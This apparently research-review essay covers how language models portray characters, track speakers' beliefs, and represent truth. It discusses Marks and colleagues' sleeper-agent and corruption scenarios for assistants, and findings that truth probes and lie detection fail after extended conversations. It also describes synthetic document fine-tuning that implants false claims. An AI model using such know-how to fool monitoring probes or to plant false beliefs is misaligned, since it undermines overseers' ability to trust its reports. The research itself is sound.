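Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average. It also made the model's own writing more varied than the other additions did.

Fiction was one of the smaller sets, so the model probably saw each novel more often during the extra steps, and this repetition may have hurt the model. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the set of translated books was smaller still, at 4.7 billion words, and didn't lower the average. The choice of tasks also matters. They cover skills such as translation, summarising, world knowledge and judging whether a review is favourable, and a novel might teach a model a great deal about jealousy without raising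 any of those scores. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot understanding, and for research into whether fantasy and historical fiction have different effects.

Newer comparisons don't isolate fiction as cleanly. In *Stacked from One* (2026), models that continued training without Books3 had higher perplexity, a measure that rises with the loss. The proposed explanation, that expert writers produced well-structured books, would apply at least as well to the non-fiction in the collection. *COIG-P* (2025) describes a Chinese dataset for preference alignment. Training on its novel-continuation examples alone raised a score for basic language ability from 4.98 to 5.69, but the model had already finished pretraining.

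Experiments on very small models suggest that the kind of story matters. *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024) found that books from Project Gutenberg were better training text than transcripts of adults talking to children or TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories. TinyStories is all fiction, so Gutenberg's advantage didn't come from being fiction. The suggested explanation is that Gutenberg's language and storylines are more complicated.

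These results give no general reason to think that training on novels makes a model better at the things developers usually test. They also provide almost no evidence for or against Elkins's claim about inner life, because none of the experiments measured how well a model predicts what real people think and do.

### Water that boils at 50°C

An author's limits become the character's limits, and in a chat model the place of the author belongs to the network. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. They give three readings:

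1. The author knows the right figure and wants the character to be wrong.
2. The author didn't want a mistake but couldn't write the character any better, perhaps because she believes the figure herself.
3. The line isn't an attempt to portray the character at all. The author might be using the digits in her book to send readers a coded message.

When the author is human, a reader could look for evidence outside the line. The first reading becomes more likely if another character laughs at the remark, and the second if every cook in the novel boils water at 50°C.

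Marks and colleagues use the readings to defend their view that a chat model's behaviour comes mainly from the assistant character it portrays. Chat models have made mistakes that no knowledgeable person would make, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". Only the third reading of such mistakes would count against their view. They think the strawberry mistake fits the second reading, because the network probably lacks the correct count too and so, as with the fictional genius, can't write an assistant who knows it.

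Another of their examples is harder to assign to one reading. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its reply, and then apologised and agreed. They guess that the network predicts that the assistant will answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because these look like trick questions, but also predicts that the assistant will be right. They compare this to an actor with contradictory stage directions. The comparison is plausible, but it shows that the second reading can explain nearly any odd mistake as a good-faith portrayal that failed. The readings therefore need tests that could distinguish them.

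### When the plot decides

Human authors also decide what happens to their characters. A novelist can ruin an honest man by writing a debt and a temptation into the plot, without giving him any dishonest wishes. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model does something similar, portraying the assistant faithfully while also predicting a story that the assistant appears in.

Marks and colleagues offer two examples of how such a story could go badly. In one, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*, the assistant starts out sincerely helpful and becomes corrupted. In the other, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*, it is an unwitting sleeper agent. The assistant has no plan to turn bad in either case, so examining its aims would reveal nothing. The cause might be an implicit author, a persona with its own intentions that one could study, or there might be no such persona, only a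 learned pattern of how such stories continue. They call this second possibility "narrative agency", though they are unsure whether it deserves the word "agency".

Foreshadowing illustrates how this could work. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I shouldn't really be showing you this file." In a thriller, a line like that leads to a betrayal. If the model gives some probability to the text being a thriller, it will also give some probability to a betrayal, whatever the assistant is like.

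Stories of corruption also start well, which makes them hard to rule out. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a conversation being such a story, and the character in these stories always behaves well for the first twenty replies. Over those replies, the story and an ordinary helpful conversation predict the same words, so the probability stays at 0.01. A developer who tested only conversations this short would see no difference between the two.

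One experiment fits the idea that a model can favour certain events as well as certain behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the assistant's task, with heads for a maths problem about dice and tails for a program to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty variants, some with the sides swapped, the model favoured whichever result led to the task that the assistant preferred, while its base model was typically close to even.

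A coin has no preferences and the assistant wasn't speaking, so the result needs another explanation. One is that post-training taught the model to predict worlds in which events go the assistant's way. Marks and colleagues also consider that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the network has developed preferences of its own. They don't think the result shows which explanation is right. If the first explanation is right, the model learned a benign plot in this case.

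Other evidence points towards mild plots. Elkins cites an analysis by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one prompt. In nearly all of them, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Elkins hypothesises that safety training discourages conflict in such stories. A model that defaults to such plots seems unlikely to steer an ordinary conversation towards *Breaking Bad*. But somebody had asked for those stories, and the default plot could be quite different when the model writes about an AI, since its training text includes many stories of betrayal involving AIs.

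## How models keep speakers and their beliefs apart

To write the dinner scene well, a model has to keep track of who is talking and what each person knows. Victor knows that the mushrooms are deadly, Ines can see it for herself, and the other guests know only what Victor tells them. A model could identify the speakers correctly and still confuse what each one knows, so researchers test speakers with quotations from novels and beliefs with short stories in which an object is moved.

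### Who said it

*The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022) describes what has become the usual test of speaker tracking. Literature students marked the speaker of each of the 35,978 quotations in 22 novels. Two students worked separately on each book and then settled their disagreements.

In about a third of the quotations, the narrator names the speaker, as in "replied Elizabeth". In another 29 per cent, the narrator uses only a pronoun or a description, such as "she said". The other 37 per cent are implicit, so the narrator gives no hint and the reader has to work out the speaker from the order of turns and the content. Even a description can take some inference. Austen gives the first speech in *Pride and Prejudice* to "his lady", meaning Mr Bennet's wife, and doesn't use the name Mrs Bennet until the second chapter. The two leading systems of the time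 named the right speaker for 62 and 63 per cent of quotations.

General-purpose language models do much better. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, long passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters. It named the right speaker 90.6 per cent of the time without training on the task.

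A specialised system has since outperformed it. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on some of the novels and tested it on others. The system assigns speakers to all the quotations in a 2,000-token window together. The table gives the percentage of quotations that each system got right on the same novels, leaving out minor characters. BookNLP+ is an older program that handles one quotation at a time.

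| System | All | Speaker named | Pronoun or description | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 78.5 | 98.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 94.5 | 99.3 | 95.5 | 89.3 |

Llama's advantage over BookNLP+ comes entirely from quotations without a named speaker, where a system has to follow the conversation. ModernBERT seems to have learned to do this largely during its original training. Before fine-tuning, its activations (the numbers a network computes at each token) already linked distant mentions of the same character. The fine-tuned versions that kept more of this information did better on the hard quotations.

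Famous novels appear many times on the web, so a model might recall who says a line rather than infer it from the passage. In the 2024 study, Michel and colleagues tested this by giving Llama a book's title and author and a passage in which they had replaced the speaker's name with one that never occurs in the book. Llama would give the original name if it relied on memory and the new name if it relied on the passage. It tended to attribute quotations more accurately in novels where it followed the altered passage more often (a rank correlation of 0.52). How often it gave the original name was barely correlated with overall accuracy (0.09) but somewhat correlated with accuracy on quotations with a named speaker (0.34).

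The students' answers could also have been in the training data. The corpus gained six more novels in June 2023, after Llama's data ended, and the model still scored 88.5 per cent on them. Michel and colleagues then annotated a novel published after that date. The 8B model scored 97.9 per cent on it, and the 70B model made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations. Memorisation can't explain those scores, but the new novel was also easy. BookNLP+ scored 98.5 per cent on it, so the models' results there are weak evidence of how they would handle difficult dialogue in an unfamiliar book.

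These tests are also easier than prediction in one respect. English novelists often name the speaker after the speech, and a system that attributes quotations can read the whole passage first, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to the words of the speech before it reaches "replied Elizabeth". A model that scores well can tell speakers apart in a finished text, but it probably does so less well while predicting.

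### What each character knows

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one version for language models, David puts wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", because David didn't see the move. In a matching story, he is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right continuation is "fridge".

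Experimenters compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

log-odds = log₂ (p(start) / p(end))

The score is positive if the model favours the place where the object started, here the garage, and negative if it favours the place where the object ended up. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 such passages to test 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The passages mention each place twice and vary the order, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the place mentioned last.

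In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds depended reliably on what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5 per cent, while 613 people who each completed one passage averaged about 82.7 per cent. Accuracy was about eight points higher with a tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which may well do better.

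The wording of the last sentence also affected the answers. Both people and models were more likely to choose the wine's starting place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt the belief, and a model could learn this from word statistics alone. The effect of wording was about as large in people as in a typical model, but what the character had seen affected people's answers far more than any tested model's.

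A model can therefore do well on some of these passages for the wrong reason. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by keeping the 192 stories but asking about the character who had moved the object, so that a passage would end "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so the answer is always "fridge". OLMo 2 13B nevertheless favoured the starting place when the sentence used "thinks". It also favoured it when David had missed the move, so his ignorance affected the model's answers about Marta.

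The model could usually say where the object was at the beginning and the end, and who moved it, so it wasn't simply confused about the facts. But when Rivière and colleagues asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the mover. A model with this fault might write Victor as though he shared his guests' mistake about the mushrooms, even though the story opens with him picking poisonous ones.

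A model can state a character's belief correctly and still fail to use it correctly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists scores on two-choice questions about stories. In stories where a character held a false belief, GPT-4 picked the right belief 98 per cent of the time and the right next action 81 per cent. When it had to infer the belief from the action, it scored 53 per cent, close to guessing. These figures are old and current models are much stronger, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gap between predicting a mental state and acting on the prediction among the weaknesses of language models.

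### Looking inside with probes

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model represents a character's belief or has found a shortcut to the answer. Researchers therefore look at the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on activations to read out some property, such as whether a statement is true. The usual form is

p(true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at a chosen place in the network, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

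If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read, though the network may not use it. The result also depends on the labels, because a probe can pick up anything that correlates with them.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B, an open model, using stories about characters' beliefs. In one example, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher's contents followed each story, with one label for whether it was true and another for whether Noor would think it true. Probes could recover the actual contents from many of the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at recovering Noor's belief, but those on a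 group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

They then tested whether the model uses this information by adding a direction from the probes to its activations while it answered questions. Without this change, Mistral answered 33 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly, worse than guessing between two options.

| Direction added | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
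|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% |
| Random | 33% | 97% |
| "The character believes this" | 30% | 96% |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 66% | 85% |

The direction for the character's belief alone made no real difference. Only the direction that combined the belief with the fact that it was false helped, and it reduced accuracy somewhat on the other stories. This is decent evidence that the model uses a representation of the mismatch between a character's belief and the facts.

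The all-knowing perspective represents what the narrator has established, or what is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the model's own belief, which claims too much, since the model has no independent information about Noor's pitcher. In the dinner scene, the equivalent would be separate representations of the narrator's view of the mushrooms and the guests' view. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that later probing of several model families found that representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, while those of a character's belief change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

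### Looking back for a character's belief

A probe can show that a belief is present in a model's activations, but not how the model computes it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that computation, mainly in Llama 3 70B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle.

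On their account, the model gets to "coffee" in the following steps:

1. It tags each character, container and drink with its order in the story, so Bob is the first character and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup together with the tag for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their tags to the last token and looks back for the drink stored with the same tags. This gives it the tag "second drink".
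4. It looks back again, using that tag, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Here they come from a second run, in which Carla comes first in the story and fills her cup with tea. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token after layer 56 into the original run, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if those layers hold the word itself. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers hold the tag "first drink", because the first drink is tea in the second story and beer in the original.

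If the story also says that Carla can observe Bob, the model attaches a further tag to that sentence and later uses it to bring Bob's information into its answer about Carla. When the activations for this sentence were copied from a story where one character could observe another into a story where no character could, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the observer would have seen.

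The stories are very regular, with two characters, two containers and instructions on when to answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases that the models answered correctly, so their work doesn't explain failures like the one with Marta. They report that the mechanism also appears in the more varied stories that Zhu and colleagues used. Within these limits, their work is the clearest evidence that models can have an orderly method for keeping characters apart. The model looks up who goes with what when the text requires it, which is more like using a filing system than having a small mind for each character.

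### A search for knowledge that found Alice

Both Zhu and Prakash knew what each character believed, because the stories said so. It is harder to find out what the model itself takes to be true, since nobody can supply labels for that. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tried to manage without labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe on the activations for both versions. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's probabilities that each version is true, the loss for a question is

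loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss alone can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter k. A probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 whenever the property holds, and the reverse otherwise, has a loss of exactly zero. Which property the probe learns therefore depends on what stands out most in the activations.

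Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, could tell if a film review was positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

They then replaced the random word with a person. The new prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added, again at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still contained the information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. In another version, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her view of each example, and nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes learned her opinion on the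 examples her outlook applied to. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

One objection is that the prompt's wording produced the result. The prompt included the statement that everyone copies Alice, followed by "What do you think?", so her opinion was the best guide to the next word. Predictors ordinarily rely on such cues, but the objection is stronger for models with post-training. An instruction-tuned model produced an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

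Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. An obvious remedy is to train the probe on questions with known answers instead, and more recent work has tested how much this helps.

### Truth on opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on labelled examples and tracked their results as a conversation went on. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each with both answers. They then recorded the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones.

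To summarise the results, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score before σ turns it into a probability, and the sum is over all questions q. If the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe gives the false answers a higher total score than the true ones.

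In the simplest test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, and the assistant went along with it, saying for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. Within three exchanges, the margin on new factual questions had turned negative. A probe for ethical judgements flipped in the same way.

A likely explanation is that the probe never detected truth. Post-training rewards true answers, so in ordinary conversations the true answer is also the one the assistant should give, and a probe can't distinguish the two. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, labelling "No" as true for the question about sound in both cases. These more robust probes had to find something that stayed the same whether or not the assistant was playing the game.

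They then replayed two existing conversations to the model as if it had written the assistant's lines. One was a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its consciousness. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The more robust probes kept working on general facts, but the margin turned negative on questions related to the conversation. After the chakra conversation, for example, the probe rated false claims about chakras as true. The percentage of questions the model answered correctly also changed.

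| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The answers counted as correct on consciousness are open to dispute, because they assume that the model has no experiences. Interpreting the chakra results does not require settling that question. The change also occurred when Gemma had not written the assistant's lines. When Lampinen and colleagues ran the consciousness conversation again with Gemma writing its own replies, the margin flipped in a similar way.

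In the most telling test on text with several voices, Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious, one arguing for and one against. After a few turns, the probe's margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The model's knowledge is unlikely to reverse with every turn, so the probe was probably tracking what the current speaker held to be true, as Andreas's view of belief would suggest.

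Science-fiction stories, which the assistant supplied at the user's request, had a much smaller effect than the conversations. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test.

Goffman's roles can describe the difference. In the replayed conversations, the assistant was the principal, since it claimed in its own voice to be a god. In the stories, it was only the author, who chose the words. Two stories are too few to be sure of this, and they differed from the conversations in other ways, including how often the assistant repeated its claims.

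Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in 21 open models. They put 100 statements before a question about a real fact and counted the fact as lost if a model had accepted it before but no longer did. Statements from well-known fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, generally caused fewer losses than statements about places invented for the experiment, such as Norminsk. The rate of lost facts often exceeded one half. A model may have learned from its training text that Bikini Bottom belongs to a cartoon, whereas nothing marks Norminsk as fictional. Dies and colleagues also counted "neither true nor false" as a lost fact, and a hundred statements about invented places could well lead a model to answer as if the question were about an invented world too.

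### Reading "the model's belief"

A truth probe can be highly accurate on held-out questions and still fail to catch a model lying. In the chakra conversation, such a probe would have classified the false claims as true. Adding training examples where the truth and the expected answer differ is a sensible precaution, but the probes that flipped in that conversation had already been trained on such examples. Contrast-consistent search did worse. When Lampinen and colleagues reran it on Gemma, its accuracy often fell below chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

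Changing the model's activations is no more reliable than reading them. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "Yes" when no conversation came before the question. After the chakra conversation, the same change pushed its answers towards "No". After the consciousness conversation it worked as intended, so success in one long conversation did not guarantee success in another.

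Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few, rather extreme conversations, and they read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't test whether the flipped representation causes anything. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3, another model family, showed the reversal on opposite day but answered the harder questions too poorly to be used in the other tests. The representations of general facts changed little, which suggests that a probe can still be useful for claims unrelated to the conversation.

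Before calling a probe's output the model's belief, a researcher could test the probe on texts in which the narrator and two characters hold different views, with a label for each. Noor's pitcher is a small example. The probe has found truth in the story if it follows the narrator throughout, or what the current speaker would say if its output changes with the speaker. Farquhar's test with Alice adds another check, since the output of a probe for the model's own view shouldn't change when a bystander states an opinion. Neither check would have caught the chakra failure, which occurred only in a long conversation where the assistant itself made the claims.

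The reading with no conversation also belongs to a speaker, Gemma's default persona, so the later readings are not necessarily departures from the model's real belief.

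## Liars, disclaimers and what the model treats as true

Training fits a model's weights to many claims that the writer rejected, such as myths that a doctor debunks and excuses that a judge doesn't accept, and the default persona answers from those same weights. If a model simply repeated whatever it had read most often, it would give a popular myth rather than a little-known correction. Models often do better than that. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests one explanation, that a model learns which speakers tend to be right.

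### Speakers who tend to be right

No source on the internet is right about everything, so a model can't learn the truth by finding one honest author and copying him. But the sources that are right about vaccines may have something in common with the sources that are right about rivers, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call a group of this kind a truthful persona. They suppose that text comes about in two stages:

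θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

Here λ is the group, θ describes one source's beliefs and style, and x is a statement from that source. This adds a level of groups above the earlier mixture of authors and speakers. Ines would belong with the field guides, and Victor with other people whose reassurances are worthless. Training on his line would then mostly change what the model expects from people like him.

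Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of such groups in Alpaca, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often get wrong answers on the internet. A probe on Alpaca's activations could predict from the question alone whether the answer would be true. It did better than guessing but was far from reliable. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65 per cent.

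They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. Separate runs used false answers or two ordinary question-answering datasets instead. The table gives the percentage of true answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
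| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so the gain on TruthfulQA must come from something more general than facts. It might be a truthful persona, or it might be a habit of answering "no", since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The last column is a useful check because it comes from a different dataset. There the gain from true answers is within the margin of error of about 11 points, while the loss from false answers is well outside it. So there is better evidence that a model can pick up a general tendency to say false things than that it can pick up a general tendency to say true ones.

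### Agents A to G

Fine-tuning can't show where the groups came from, so Joshi and colleagues created their own training text. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. An operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Imaginary agents wrote equations with these operators, and every equation began with its agent's label. A truthful agent used the true meaning with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful one with a probability between 0 and 0.2. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on these equations alone.

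In the main experiment, seven agents used four operators, and the training data left out the fourth operator for agents D to G.

| Agent | Operators 1 to 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| C | Mostly false | Mostly false |
| D | Mostly false | Held out |
| E and F | Mixed | Held out |
| G | Mostly true | Held out |

The model had never seen G use the fourth operator, but it gave G the true answer. It gave D the false answer, and its answers for E and F varied much more from run to run.

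The groups help because an agent's answers on some operators predict its answers on others. Suppose truthful agents use an operator's true meaning 90 per cent of the time, untruthful ones 10 per cent, and a new agent is equally likely to be either. If the agent gets one equation right on each of three operators, the probability that it is truthful is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³), or about 0.999. The chance that it also gets an equation right on a fourth operator is then about 0.90. If an agent's honesty on one operator were unrelated to its honesty on the others, that chance would still be 0.5.

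Joshi and colleagues then removed the truthful group. In this version A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the four operators, with little overlap. Some agent still gave the true answer for every operator, so the model saw all the truths it had seen before. But its answers for the held-out operator no longer followed a clear pattern, and it even gave false ones for G, the most truthful agent. The trained agent most like G agreed with it on two operators and used the false meaning of the fourth. The model had copied this agent, which is a sensible way to predict G's answers even though it is a poor way to find the truth.

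In the version with a truthful group, probes could recover both answers to a held-out equation just before the model output one. For D, a probe found the true answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the answer to an unrelated operation. For G, a probe found the false answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the unrelated one. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output one according to the agent. If large models do the same, a liar's claims stay in the weights even when the honest persona never states them.

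The toy world is easier for a model to learn from than the web. Every equation names its agent, false answers are as easy to compute as true ones, and truthful agents agree about nearly everything. No author quotes an agent to reject its claim. Joshi and colleagues mention that labels on fact-checking sites might give a model another way to sort true statements from false ones. Such labels only help if the model learns from them during training. Researchers can test whether it does by putting false claims in the training text.

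### Writing documents for a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Their version has three steps:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
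2. A language model plans news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that fit this world, writes them, and then criticises and revises them.
3. They fine-tune an existing model on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss.

For most experiments, they used the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, stopped the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers. They implanted 24 claims of four kinds, one at a time.

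| Kind of claim | Example | Could a probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| False version of a known event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
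| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The last column comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with twenty false claims and twenty true ones. Ordinary truth probes were much easier to fool. On the 70B model, they classified most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false.

Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim when it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it under pressure and represents it the way it represents known facts. By the first two tests, the method worked well except on some of the absurd claims. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, used that temperature in code for a smart oven. A model trained to accept that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when 59 per cent had rejected it, defended the false result through a long argument with a second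 model. Telling models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense only slightly reduced their reliance on the false claim.

Training on the absurd claims produced only partial belief. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could find the error when Slocum and colleagues showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong.

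### Warnings and pretence

All these documents present the claim as true, as a sincere author would. An appendix to the study reports what happens when the model is also told during training that the claim is false. Plain warnings weakened the implanted belief mainly when the claim was absurd. When the claim was more plausible, the model could still come to act on it despite reading throughout training that it was false. Training the model to pretend that the claim was true prevented the belief from forming.

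This is puzzling at first, because a reader who believed the warnings would learn from thousands of such documents only that surprisingly many people write about a false baking temperature. Both kinds of training also make clear that the claim shouldn't be taken as fact.

The loss probably explains this. As with "safe" and "deadly" in the dinner scene, the push on a token depends on the probability the model already gave it. In an invented example, a document opens with a warning that it contains errors, and the model, which has learned that cakes bake at 350°F, gives "450" a probability of 0.2. The slope of the loss is then −0.8. If the model has instead been told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F, it may give "450" a probability of 0.95, and the slope is only −0.05. The document with the warning would therefore push sixteen times as hard. It would also change weights that the model uses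 for other questions about cakes, and nothing in the training teaches the model to answer those questions differently from the document.

On this view, the pretence already gives the model the claim and a reason to repeat it, so training has little to add to the weights. (Researchers have applied the same reasoning to bad behaviour, using instructions that ask for it during training.) A warning gives a judgement of the claim but doesn't make its details easier to predict. The explanation would be much weaker if each warning also stated the claim, because the model could then predict "450" in both cases.

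Post-training may also contribute. A chat model has been trained extensively to play a part when asked and drop it afterwards, but it has probably seen few documents that argue at length for something their own heading calls false. The first explanation concerns how surprising the words are, and the second concerns who is speaking. An experiment could separate them by having a narrator state the claim in full and reject it, with no instruction to pretend.

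The absurd claims fit either explanation. When the model already has strong knowledge that contradicts a claim, a warning agrees with what it knows, and the model can treat the documents as examples of mistakes people make. It has much less knowledge to contradict a false story about a golfer.

Models also have trouble with negation, which may weaken warnings. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. They also found components inside the models that suppress the original answer and promote an alternative, such as "Paris". The study tested prompts, so it doesn't show how training on a negated sentence changes the weights. But its results make it less safe to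 assume that a model treats "this is false" as a careful person would.

Slocum and colleagues also tested pretence without training. They described the false world in the model's prompt and asked it to answer as if the description were true. The model did well on direct questions but worse when told to examine its own reasoning. Prompted pretence can therefore look like belief when the model is asked only direct questions. The fine-tuned models kept their claims when told to examine their reasoning, which is good evidence that they weren't just pretending.

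### Does it matter who says it?

If a model learns groups of speakers, it ought to learn more from the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggest that models do this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They suggest that a model can learn during training what trustworthy documents look like, without being told which sources to trust, and then learn more from new documents that look the same. Such a model would learn less from a hoax site than from a medical journal, even if both used the same words about mushrooms.

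Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect in their own documents and found little. They compared the original corpus with four revised versions. One replaced the invented people and institutions with famous real ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. None of these three changes affected how firmly the model accepted the claim. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which reduced acceptance on some tests. One of those tests uses a highly technical account of the false world, so acceptance may have fallen there simply because the model was less familiar with the wording.

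These results conflict less than they seem to. All of Slocum's versions looked like honest writing, and none came from a source with a record of lying. The model may treat a respectable invented institute and a respectable real one as the same kind of source. Still, if names mattered much, removing the sources altogether should have had some effect. It seems that 40,000 documents that agree with one another can outweigh what a model knows about which sources are reliable.

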